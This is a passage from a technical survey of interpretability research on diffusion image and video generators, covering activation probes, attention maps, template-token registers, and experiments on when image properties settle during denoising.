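| Layer | Pets | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.5 | 9.4 | 25.4 |
| First up block | 9.9 | 15.7 | 29.1 |
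| Second up block | 8.6 | 21.3 | 34.3 |
| Third up block | 9.7 | 25.6 | 36.4 |

Bottleneck features matched classes best for the broad collections, probably because general shape is enough to tell an elephant from a sailing ship. The second up block did best for breeds, which require finer detail. On pet photos, bottleneck features tended to group together animals in similar positions, while features of the third up block responded to textures such as grass.

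The measure is crude because class numbers are arbitrary. A feature whose ten pictures are split evenly between classes 3 and 4 gets a standard deviation of 0.5, while one split evenly between classes 1 and 37 gets 18, although both are equally mixed. The small differences for pets would be weak evidence alone, but the researchers also trained a classifier on the same layers. It identified 88.6% of breeds from the second up block and 70.0% from the bottleneck. The classifier has 40 million weights and can do much of the recognition itself, so the comparison between layers is more informative than either score. That comparison is still imperfect because the bottleneck's coarser grid gives the classifier less spatial detail.

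Noise affected coarse and fine information differently. On a scale from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise), breed features were most specific at 25, while Caltech-101 features in the bottleneck, which capture broader categories, were most specific at 200. The Caltech-101 score was 8.2 at that level, compared with 11.9 for clean pictures and 16.7 at 500 (lower is more specific). Because generation runs from noise to a clean image, broad categories become clearest before breeds do. But *Revelio* used real photographs with added noise and no prompt, and its noise levels stopped at 500, so it covers only the later half of the process and not the noisier early steps that Chen and colleagues studied.

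DiT, a diffusion transformer, classified breeds with the same 88.6% accuracy using activations from one of its middle blocks. But maps of its activations didn't show the clear regions visible in Stable Diffusion's, so matching accuracy doesn't mean that two models organise a picture in the same way.

### Stopping poor runs early

Two probes from 2026 use early activations to save computing time. People often generate several pictures from different starting noise and keep only the best, so a probe that identified poor runs early would let them stop those runs. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) trained probes on activations to predict the scores that the finished picture would get from automatic scoring models such as ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. For Stable Diffusion 2, the rank correlation between predicted and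 actual ImageReward scores was 0.70 after 10% of the run and 0.99 after 20%. Running five candidates for 20% of the steps and finishing only the one with the highest predicted score takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36 of the computing time needed to finish all five.

*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead made predictions from the cross-attention maps for the prompt's words. On three generators, the rank correlations between these predictions and the final ImageReward scores were 0.45 to 0.52 after one of 25 steps and 0.69 to 0.76 after five.

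A probe's predictions can correlate highly with the scores without showing which run of a prompt is better, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose two pictures for an easy prompt score 1.4 and 1.5, and two for a hard prompt score 0.1 and 0.2. If a probe predicts 1.45 for both easy pictures and 0.15 for both hard ones, its predictions are almost perfectly correlated with the scores but don't show which picture in either pair is better. Guo and colleagues' probes even receive the prompt as an input for most of the scores.

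The improvement in the selected pictures is therefore a better test. When Cui and colleagues' probe chose among ten candidates, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX, even though the correlation was higher on FLUX. Guo and colleagues report a much larger rise on FLUX, from 0.92 to 1.79 with five candidates. But in a separate test on 1,000 captions, their probe reached only about 1.36 with ten candidates and 1.45 with 100, compared with about 0.95 without selection. More candidates should give better results, so these scores are hard to reconcile with the 1.79, and the smaller gain is the safer estimate.

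## Attention maps: which word acts where in the image

Plotting the cross-attention weights for one word of the prompt gives a rough map of where in the image that word may act. Unlike Chen and colleagues' probes, these maps require neither property labels nor separate training for each layer and step.

Let $h_i$ be the activation at image position $i$ and $x_j$ the vector for word $j$. A cross-attention layer turns the first into a query, $q_i = W_q h_i$, and the second into a key, $k_j = W_k x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_v x_j$. Then

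$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weights $a_{ij}$ at each position sum to 1, and the output $o_i$ is what the position receives. Suppose a position on a monkey's face has scaled scores of 2 for "monkey" and 0 for "hat" and "walking". Its weights are then 0.79 for "monkey" and about 0.11 for each of the others. Each layer has several heads with their own matrices, so a single word has many maps at every denoising step.

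### Heat maps for prompt words

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps into one heat map per word. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every map to the size of the picture and adds them up over all steps $t$, layers $l$ and heads $h$:

$$D_j[x,y] = \sum_{t,l,h} \tilde a^{(t,l,h)}_{j}[x,y]$$

To get an outline, they kept the pixels that reached at least 40% of the map's maximum.

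They had Stable Diffusion 2.0 generate pictures from 100 captions, traced the objects named in the captions by hand, and compared DAAM's outlines with the tracings. The score was the mean intersection over union (mIoU), where each comparison divides the area two outlines share by the total area they cover. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or 43%. On 80 common types of object, DAAM scored 64.8%. The best model trained on outlines of those types scored 84.0%, and the better of two methods trained without labels scored 35.8%. For words that have no clear outline, human raters judged the maps, rating those for verbs and adjectives close to "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

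The maps also helped describe a common failure. When asked for "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often drew only one of the animals. Across 1,000 prompts that named two objects, both appeared in 52% of pictures if the objects were of the same kind and in 61% if they weren't. When the two words' maps overlapped little, more than 70% of pictures were correct, compared with at most 36% when they overlapped heavily. The overlap may not be the cause, because when a picture contains only one animal, both words' maps can fall on it.

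DAAM is now mostly of historical interest. It gives all attention heads equal weight, although *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) points out that some respond to a given concept much more than others. It also adds up the maps from all steps, which discards timing. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) preserves timing by comparing the maps step by step. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) object that attribution maps show where a concept is but not when it forms. The larger problem is that newer generators no longer have the separate cross-attention layers that DAAM uses.

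### Concept vectors that read the image without changing it

Diffusion transformers such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 put the text and image tokens into one sequence, and every token can attend to every other:

$$[o_{txt},\,o_{img}] = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{txt},Q_{img}]\,[K_{txt},K_{img}]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_{txt},V_{img}]$$

In a U-Net, the vector for a word is the same at every layer. Here the text tokens also gather information from the image, so they change from layer to layer. A word that isn't in the prompt has no vector at layer 10, because it hasn't passed through the first nine layers alongside the image. Adding the word to the prompt would give it a vector, but would also change the image.

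Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, got around this with extra vectors that the image can't see. The method needs no training:

1. The user names some concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", and the text encoder turns each into a vector.
2. At each layer, the concept vectors get queries, keys and values from the matrices that the model already uses for the prompt.
3. The concepts attend to the image tokens and to one another. The image and prompt tokens attend only to each other, exactly as before, so the picture stays the same.
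4. The concept vectors then pass through the rest of the layer in the same way as the prompt's vectors, ready for the next one.

For the map, the researchers ignore the attention weights and compare what the image tokens and the concepts received. With $o_x$ for the attention outputs of the image tokens and $o_c$ for those of the concepts, the map is

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^\top)$$

with the softmax taken over the concepts. If "cat" has the output (3, 0), "grass" has (0, 3) and a patch has (2, 1), the dot products are 6 and 3, and the patch scores 0.95 for "cat". An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another. This score measures whether the two have ended up with similar information.

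Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs with known outlines. They added noise to each photograph, passed it through Flux and averaged the maps from the last 10 of 18 layers. These are the mIoU scores in percent:

| Method | Model | ImageNet photos | Pascal VOC, one type of object | Pascal VOC, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
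| Raw attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most useful because both use the same generator. Letting the concepts attend to one another also helped. Without it, the score on ImageNet photos fell from 71.0% to 62.0%. Helbling and colleagues suggest that this attention keeps the concepts from all describing the same thing. The maps were best at a noise level of 500 out of 1,000, rather than on clean photographs.

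These scores show that the outputs carry information about where named objects are. But the method received the name of the right object for each photograph, along with background words, so the scores don't show that Flux could have found the objects unaided. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports that the original test also used an artificial prompt that listed the concepts, and reruns the benchmark with an empty prompt. *MMDiff* (2026) uses concept vectors for words such as "object" and "background" to extract spatial maps while the model generates an image.

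### Template tokens that come to hold meaning

Many recent generators encode text with a language model that expects input formatted as a chat. Qwen-Image, an open diffusion transformer, therefore wraps every prompt in the same text. It discards the opening instructions but keeps the five *template tokens* that follow the prompt: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

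*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports that image tokens attend more to these five tokens than to a short prompt. With the prompt "An apple", the five tokens received 23% of the image tokens' attention and the prompt received 2%. Most of the rest went to image tokens. Across 553 short prompts, the template tokens received 76% of the attention that went to text. With prompts averaging 82 tokens, their share fell to 29%, but each still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token. On the short prompts, the template tokens' share of attention to text was 92% in FLUX.2 and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo.

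Tokens that attract this much attention are known as *attention sinks*, and researchers usually assume that they have little content. This is nearly true of the template tokens when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues averaged these tokens over 100 prompts, then replaced the real ones with this average for 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the new pictures and the originals was 0.99.

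The template tokens behave differently inside the generator. To find out where they get their content, Li and colleagues blocked parts of their attention, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. When the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, the model still drew an apple. When they couldn't attend to the image, the apple disappeared once the block covered the first two layers. The researchers conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first layer and moves from there to the template tokens in the second. Later layers read it back from the template tokens, which serve as *registers*, or storage.

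A second test ran "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one attention head at a time. When the copying started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads. When it started with the heads that attend most to the prompt, no banana appeared, and the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model generates for an empty prompt. If the image kept taking information from the prompt's words, copying the heads that attend most to those words should have produced the banana.

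This transplant doesn't isolate the template tokens, because it also copies the queries, keys and values of the image tokens. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced one group of tokens at a time. Replacing the template tokens in a fraction of the layers disrupted the apple, while replacing the prompt tokens left it almost unchanged until nearly all layers were affected. Neither replacement produced a banana. So the template tokens are important for keeping the apple, but they don't determine the object alone, and Li and colleagues accept that the image tokens in particular carry part of its identity. The tests used a single denoising step of a model distilled to generate images in two steps, so they don't show how these roles might shift over a full run.

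The researchers got broader evidence by switching off 288 heads in the standard model during the last 80% of the steps and measuring how often the pictures contained what the prompt asked for. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.5% without the heads that attend most to the prompt, to 69.6% without those that attend most to the template, and to 51.3% without a random selection. They left all heads on for the first 20% of steps, which are more sensitive, so reading the prompt may still matter there.

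Models without a chat template can store information in similar places. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 fill out short prompts with padding tokens. *Padding Tone* (2025) replaced the prompt's words with blank padding before every attention layer of Flux, leaving only the padding tokens that had been processed alongside the words. The images still had an average CLIP score of 0.22 with the prompt, compared with 0.33 normally and 0.10 when every token was blank. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the image was cozy but otherwise matched the prompt poorly. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, whose text vectors stay fixed during generation, made no real use of padding.

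Word-by-word maps are incomplete for all these models. A map for "apple" in Qwen-Image shows which patches attend to the word "apple", but in later layers a patch may get much of its information about the apple from an end-of-turn marker. ConceptAttention should be less affected because a patch's output includes whatever it received from any token, but its maps don't show which token supplied the information.

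### Matching points across video frames

Video generators use the same joint attention over all frames, so a patch in one frame can attend to patches in another. In *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, Nam, Son and colleagues (2025) studied whether this attention follows objects as they move. Their method, DiffTrack, takes the query of a point in the first frame and finds the position in a later frame whose key matches it best. They compared the matches with the output of CoTracker, a separate tracking model, on 100 videos generated by CogVideoX-2B.

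Accuracy alone can't show whether a layer's matches matter. Nam and colleagues therefore combined it with how much attention a point gives to its best match and how much it gives to other frames in total. By this score, layers 13, 17 and 21 out of 30 stood out. Matching improved over most of the 50 denoising steps and weakened slightly at the end. Early on, while the model laid out the scene, the patches attended mostly to the text and to their own frame. Later, they attended mostly to other frames.

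Some of the other layers would have looked convincing on a single measure. In one group, each point attended strongly to its own starting position in every later frame. These layers were matching positions, so their maps would be right only for things that don't move. Other layers found the correct matches with high confidence but gave about half of their attention to the text, so their matches had little influence on the result.

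The researchers also intervened on layers 13, 17 and 21. At every step they ran the model a second time with the attention between frames set to zero in those layers, then pushed the normal noise estimate away from the one this run produced, just as classifier-free guidance pushes it away from the estimate made without a prompt. Raters preferred the motion in the new videos to that in ordinary videos in 85% of comparisons for CogVideoX-2B, and in 59% for the larger CogVideoX-5B, where the intervention used three of its own layers. This supports the view that these layers affect motion, but only indirectly, because the raters did not judge videos made without the attention between frames.

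### From attention to cause

A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value, and an attention map shows only the weight. Suppose a patch gives 90% of its attention to a line break with the value (0.1, 0) and 10% to "apple" with the value (0, 5). The line break contributes (0.09, 0) and "apple" contributes (0, 0.5), more than five times as much. If two tokens have the same value, moving attention from one to the other changes the map but not the output. For this reason, *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) warns that attention can give plausible explanations that don't reflect what the model relies on.

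Editing experiments show that cross-attention maps affect the generated image. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method from 2022, keeps a picture's layout by reusing its maps while the text changes. Tang and colleagues used this method to test adjectives. They fixed all the maps from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey or wooden. The map for "rusty" had covered much of the picture, so it correctly showed where the adjective would act. The kind of change depended on the value vectors, which a map doesn't show.

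In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3. They did this at each generation step, and the token was nearly always a text token. Over 553 prompts, the average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, changed by only 0.0005. But blocking the top token for all heads together changed the pictures by 0.35 on a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.05 for a random token. The most-attended token therefore affected the picture's appearance but had almost no effect on how well it matched the prompt.

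This seems to conflict with the vanishing apple in Qwen-Image, but the two studies used different models and interventions. Li and colleagues cut all the template tokens off from the image in the first two layers, before those tokens had picked up any content. Wu and Summa's main tests blocked attention to only one to five tokens per head, in one to three later layers, so other tokens or layers may have supplied the same information.

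Suppressing attention sinks may not fix a failure, even when the two occur together. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on captions with section headings, and the heading markers became sinks. The generator scored 78.6 out of 100 on a benchmark with prompts in that format, but 55.5 with ordinary prompts. A version trained with a mechanism that suppresses sinks scored only 59.0 with ordinary prompts.

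A sharp map can also correspond to the wrong word. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that highlight a dog when the user asks for "cat", because related words have similar vectors. Suppose the vector for "cat" is 0.6 times the vector for "dog" plus a remainder. If a map depends linearly on the word's vector, the map for "cat" then contains the map for "dog" at 60% strength. The average cosine similarity among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 0.59. This argument is only approximate for DAAM, because DAAM uses a softmax. ConceptAttention's softmax could add another problem, because it divides each patch among the given concepts. If those are only "cat" and "grass", patches showing a dog would probably be assigned to "cat".

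To make a word's map more specific, Bilgiç and colleagues first remove from the word's vector whatever it shares with a list of competing words. A simpler check is to request a map for something that isn't in the picture. If the map for "cat" outlines a dog as neatly as the map for "dog" does, the "dog" map has located the main object but gives little evidence that the model represents it as a dog.

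## Switching the prompt midway to find when the image is settled

To find out how long the prompt influences an image, researchers change the prompt partway through generation and check whether the finished image follows the new one. If a late change no longer affects some property of the image, that property is already settled, at least as far as the prompt is concerned. The mathematics of denoising explains why properties settle before generation ends and why they do so at different times.

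### Why an image settles in stages

Suppose the only possible images are the numbers +1 and −1, which are equally common, and the model sees one of them with Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ added. If the noisy value is $x$, the odds of +1 against −1 are

$$\frac{\exp\bigl(-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2\bigr)} = e^{2x/\sigma^2}$$

The best guess, again an average over the possible clean images, is

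$$\hat x_0 = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

At $x = 0.2$, the best guess is 0.05 if $\sigma$ is 2, 0.66 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and almost 1 if $\sigma$ is 0.2. The same noisy value is stronger evidence for +1 when there is less noise.

The sampler moves $x$ towards the best guess. With $\sigma$ at 2, the guess of 0.05 is closer to zero than $x$ is, so the step removes most of $x$'s small lead. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the guess of 0.66 is farther from zero, so the step increases the lead. The switch happens at $\sigma = 1$ because, near zero, the guess $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ is about $x/\sigma^2$, which is farther from zero than $x$ only when $\sigma$ is below 1. As $\sigma$ falls below 1, the distribution of noisy values also splits from a single peak at zero into two.

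Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same two-value dataset. In physics, symmetry breaking occurs when a system settles into one of two outcomes that its rules make equally likely, as when a cooling magnet acquires a north pole at one end. In their version of diffusion, the image's weight falls as the noise grows. During generation, values near zero stop returning to zero once that weight rises to 0.64, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.19. This happens slightly before two peaks appear, so the exact threshold depends on the process and the criterion.

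They also looked for a threshold in models trained on real images, by skipping the first part of generation and starting from pure noise at a later step. As they moved the starting point later, image quality barely changed at first and then fell sharply. When they started from noise fitted to the statistics of noisy training images, they could skip more than half of the noise range and improve the results of fast samplers. On small pictures of faces, with ten steps, the FID score (a distance between generated and real images; lower is better) fell from 36.7 to 23.8. The split between any two images came much later than this first threshold, so real data have more than one threshold.

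The number of pixels helps explain the order. Suppose two groups of pictures differ by ±0.1 in each of 10,000 pixels. Combining the evidence from all the pixels gives the two-value problem with values of ±10 (0.1 × √10,000), so the groups separate when $\sigma$ falls below 10. If the groups differ by the same amount only in a detail covering 100 pixels, they separate later, when $\sigma$ falls below 1.

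Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derived a formula for the first split, which they call *speciation*. In their process the image has weight $e^{-t}$, and the split comes at

$$t_S = \tfrac12 \log \Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. For ImageNet pictures of pandas and seashores, $\Lambda$ was 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32. The formula therefore puts the split at an image weight of 0.57 for the small pictures and 0.29 for the larger ones, so the larger pictures settle while there is more noise.

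To test the formula, the researchers ran generation up to some point, copied the noisy image, and finished the two copies with different fresh noise. They used five image datasets with only two classes each, which suits a formula based on a single direction. If they copied the image early, the two finished pictures belonged to the same class about half the time, as expected by chance, but if they copied it late, the classes almost always matched. When they rescaled time by the predicted $t_S$, the curves showing how often the classes matched looked very similar across the datasets.

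In a later regime, which Biroli and colleagues call *collapse*, each run heads for one training image. This means the model has memorised its data. They demonstrated collapse with small training sets, such as 200 pictures, and expect large datasets and imperfect learning to prevent it in practice.

In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) extended the theory to many groups. A *critical window* is a short stretch of generation in which a particular feature of the image settles. They proved that such windows exist for a broad class of mixtures if images with the feature are closer to one another than to images without it. The window's timing depends on the logarithm of the distances between groups. If the groups are nested, as with animals, cats and brown cats, the broadest one settles first. *Blink of an eye* (2025) found that for two equal Gaussian clusters, the width of the window doesn't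 depend on the number of dimensions.

Measurements on trained models agree with the predicted order. For small CIFAR-10 images, *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) reports that the choice between vehicle and animal settles at about twice the noise level at which the choice of which animal settles. The ratio varies from 1.75 to 2.5 depending on how strictly one defines "settled".

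### Adding noise to an image and regenerating it

A second kind of experiment starts from a finished picture. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs, up to a chosen level out of 1,000, then had a diffusion model remove it without a prompt or class label. If the new picture nearly always shows the same class as the original, the noisy image still contained enough information to determine the class.

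With a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At a noise level of about 500, the class changed abruptly. Above that level, some details of the original still survived in the new object. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and then a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

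To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues passed 10,000 original images and their regenerated versions through an image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. In the last layer, which represents the class, the similarity dropped sharply around the halfway point. In the first layers, which respond to local features, the similarity fell gradually and was higher than in any other layers after the class had changed.

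"Coarse first, fine later" is only roughly right, because some details survive noise that erases the class. Ho and colleagues had concluded from a few examples that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, but Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree. They explain their result with an artificial dataset in which a class determines a few parts, each part determines smaller parts, and so on. With many levels, the chance of recovering the class changes abruptly at one noise level, while the chance of recovering the smallest parts changes smoothly.

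The halfway figure isn't universal. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the class change at 60–70% of the noise range, using CLIP embeddings of pictures regenerated from 344 originals. These pictures are regenerated from new noise, whereas Biroli and colleagues' copies continue from the same noisy image. Li and Chen expect regeneration to give a threshold at a lower noise level, because the added noise can change a feature. But regeneration works even with samplers that add no fresh noise, for which two copies of the same noisy image would develop identically.

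### Early prompt switches

Researchers can switch a text-to-image generator's prompt partway through a run to see whether the image can still change. *eDiff-I* (2022) reports that switching captions in the last 7% of denoising left the picture the same, while switching within the first 40% changed it completely. In an example from *AID* (2024), the prompt was "dog" for the first 5 of 25 steps and "car" for the rest, and the model still drew a dog. That switch came 20% of the way through the run, when *eDiff-I*'s result would suggest a car. The two papers used different models and prompts, so a few examples can't establish a general point at which the image is settled.

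*Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) divides generation into three intervals. It starts with a prompt such as "Two balls on the street" and replaces "balls" with another word in later intervals, but only in the values of the cross-attention layers. Changing the word from the second interval onwards produced pyramids or mugs in the same layout as the balls. Changing it again in the third interval gave them the texture of a third object. The first interval therefore controls layout, the second controls the shapes of objects, and the third controls fine visual detail.

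*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) removed the prompt partway through a 50-step run. The prompt mainly determined the image's overall shape during the early steps, and the model then filled in the details without it.

Newer generators also show a recognisable layout early. *CAST* (2026) uses CLIP to compare the predicted clean image with the prompt at every step. The similarity rises steeply, then levels off after about 11% of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. This shows when the prompt's content becomes visible, but not whether a new prompt could still change the image.

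### Measuring when a concept can still enter the picture

Sammani and colleagues turned prompt switching into a systematic measurement, which they call *prompt-conditioned intervention* (PCI). It requires no training and no access to activations:

1. Choose a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and a concept prompt that adds one thing, such as "a realistic photo of an old person".
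2. Generate pictures with the base prompt from many different starting noises. Discard any starting noise that already produces the concept.
3. Generate again from the remaining starting noises, but switch to the concept prompt at a chosen step.
4. Show each finished picture to Qwen-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, and ask whether it contains the concept.
5. Calculate the share of "yes" answers, then repeat the procedure for every possible switching step.

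The result is a curve of *concept insertion success*. The researchers used 100 starting noises for each curve and about 800 concept descriptions. The descriptions covered demographics, objects, clothing, accessories, actions, materials, colours, surroundings and styles, each in eight contexts. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev.

They summarise each curve $C(\tau)$ by its *crossing times*:

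$$\tau_q = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge q\}$$

$\tau$ falls from 1 at the noisy start to 0 at the finished picture, so a larger crossing time means an earlier step. If $\tau_{50}$ is 0.7, switching the prompt after 30% of the run still works half the time; if it is 0.4, the same is true after 60% of the run. The difference between $\tau_{70}$ and $\tau_{50}$ shows how abruptly switching stops working.

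Several checks suggest that the curves don't depend much on incidental choices. Four vision-language models gave closely matching curves for animals. Five wordings of the base prompt shifted the values slightly but kept the general pattern. Using more than 100 starting noises hardly improved stability. For abstract concepts such as "elegant", the three larger models agreed, while the smallest gave fewer "yes" answers. The models may still make the same mistakes, because they were compared with one another and not with people.

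Stable Diffusion often puts mountains in a landscape when the prompt doesn't mention them, and those pictures would count as successes even if switching the prompt did nothing. Discarding their starting noises is necessary, but it changes what the curve measures, because the remaining noises are the ones least likely to produce mountains. If too few remained, the researchers also used guidance to steer the base picture away from the concept. The curve therefore shows how late one can add a mountain to a landscape that would otherwise have had none, not when mountains usually form.

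### What settles early and what settles late

In all five models, properties of the whole picture settled first. The researchers could change the style, time of day, weather, season or colour only by switching the prompt early, and switching abruptly stopped working after that. Age and gender settled around the middle of generation. Ethnicity settled later than the other demographic properties in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

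Accessories such as glasses were typically the last human property to settle. The table gives their crossing times, with the share of the run that is already over in brackets:

| Model | Switch works 70% of the time | Switch works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 (42%) | 0.46 (54%) |
| SDXL | 0.53 (47%) | 0.41 (59%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.62 (38%) | 0.53 (47%) |

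In Stable Diffusion 3.5, physical traits had a 50% crossing time of 0.69, which corresponds to switching the prompt about 31% of the way through the run, compared with 47% for accessories.

Sammani and colleagues also conclude that the two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, settle earlier and more abruptly than the other three. Part of this difference may come from the time scale. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the noise has 3.4 times the weight of the image halfway through. A flow model mixes the two linearly, so they have equal weight halfway through, and the noise has 3.4 times the image's weight at $\tau = 0.77$. If a property settled at that ratio in both models, its crossing time would be 0.5 in one and 0.77 in the other. Stable Diffusion's own schedule is gentler, so the gap would be smaller, but in the same direction. The step matters to someone editing pictures, but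 a claim that flow models form concepts differently would need a comparison at equal noise.

### Unusual combinations need an earlier switch

The same concept can settle at different times in different scenes. In SDXL, a prompt switch could add a baby to a playground later in generation than to a bus stop, while the reverse held for a teenager. A switch could also add medical scrubs later to a person in a hospital than to a person in the street, and the reverse held for a suit. Animals could be added much later to a countryside scene than to a living room. The prompt also had to be switched earlier to produce a female football player or a male cashier.

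The two-value example suggests a reason. Let +1 stand for a picture with the new concept and −1 for one without it, and suppose that the new prompt makes +1 $r$ times as likely as −1. The odds of +1 become

$$r\,e^{2x/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the picture leans slightly away from the concept, at $x = -0.2$. If the combination is common in the training data, $r$ might be 9. The chance of +1 is then 0.89 at $\sigma = 2$, 0.64 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and only 0.0004 at $\sigma = 0.2$, so the evidence in the noisy image eventually outweighs the prompt. If the combination is rare, the model may have learned a weaker association, with $r$ at 2. The chance is then 0.64 at $\sigma = 2$ but only 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so the weaker prompt has to be introduced while there is more noise.

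Sammani and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and another is possible. A horse in a living room may need an early switch because the model has to rearrange the furniture to fit a large animal. That wouldn't explain the female football player, though, since replacing a man with a woman takes about as much rearrangement on a football pitch as elsewhere.

When the new prompt added two concepts at once, the concepts in most pairs behaved much as they did separately. For example, "female" and "Asian" each had a similar curve whether added alone or together. "Female" and "sketch" interacted, and both could enter the picture later when added together than when added alone.

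### Choosing when to edit

The curves also help with editing. An early switch makes the new concept more likely to appear, but lets more of the picture change. Sammani and colleagues tested this trade-off on 88 pairs of prompts with 20 starting noises each, or 1,760 edited pictures. They compared PCI with two existing editing methods, NTI+P2P and Stable Flow, using three CLIP-based scores, where higher is better. *Preservation* is the similarity between the pictures before and after the edit. *Match* is the similarity between the edited picture and the new prompt. *Direction* measures whether the picture's embedding moved in the same direction as the prompt's.

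| Method | Preservation | Match | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| PCI, switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| PCI, switch at 50% success | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| PCI, switch at 60% success | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| PCI, switch at 70% success | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| PCI, switch at 90% success | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

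Switching at 50% success beat both existing methods on all three scores. At 60% and 70%, the edits were stronger, but NTI+P2P preserved the original slightly better. The researchers recommend switching at 50% to 70% and say no single value works for every edit.

The method is simple to apply once the curves are available, but producing them takes a lot of computation. One curve with 50 switching steps and 100 starting noises requires generating 5,000 complete images. Testing fewer steps would reduce that number.

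### What finished pictures can't show

PCI measures only the final picture. If a late switch to "old" fails, the new word may not have affected the activations, or the activations may have represented it with too few steps left to redraw the face. PCI's curve is the same in either case. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) instead predicts properties of the finished picture from intermediate states of the run. Prediction and intervention can give different times for when a property is settled, as they did for the position of objects in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

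When an image settles also depends on the kind of intervention. Prompt switches can change style only early in generation, but Tinaz and colleagues could still change it midway by steering sparse autoencoder features. A higher guidance scale might also change when the image settles.

Reversing the switch gives direct evidence of this dependence. Sammani and colleagues started with the concept prompt and switched to the base prompt to see how late they could remove a concept. Removal usually stopped working much earlier in generation than insertion did. They suggest that the first steps had already steered the model toward the concept.

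Switching to the base prompt may also remove nothing, because an old person is still "a person". In the two-value example, a neutral prompt sets $r$ to 1, so the outcome depends only on whether $x$ is already positive or negative. A switch from "night" to "morning" is different because the new prompt contradicts the old one, and the researchers found that such pairs behaved differently. They treat insertion as the main measure because deletion was less stable and harder to interpret.

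### When video models settle on a solution

In a video, a whole course of action can settle during generation, such as a route through a maze. Video diffusion models denoise all frames together, so they can represent the end of the route as early as its beginning. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) decoded the predicted clean video at successive steps of a version of Wan2.2 trained on visual puzzles. Early predictions often showed several solutions at once, such as a robot taking both the upper and the lower path, or overlapping circles of different sizes. Later predictions showed only one solution. These overlaps appeared in 72% of 200 examples, and the researchers concluded that the model explores several candidates and gradually eliminates the wrong ones.

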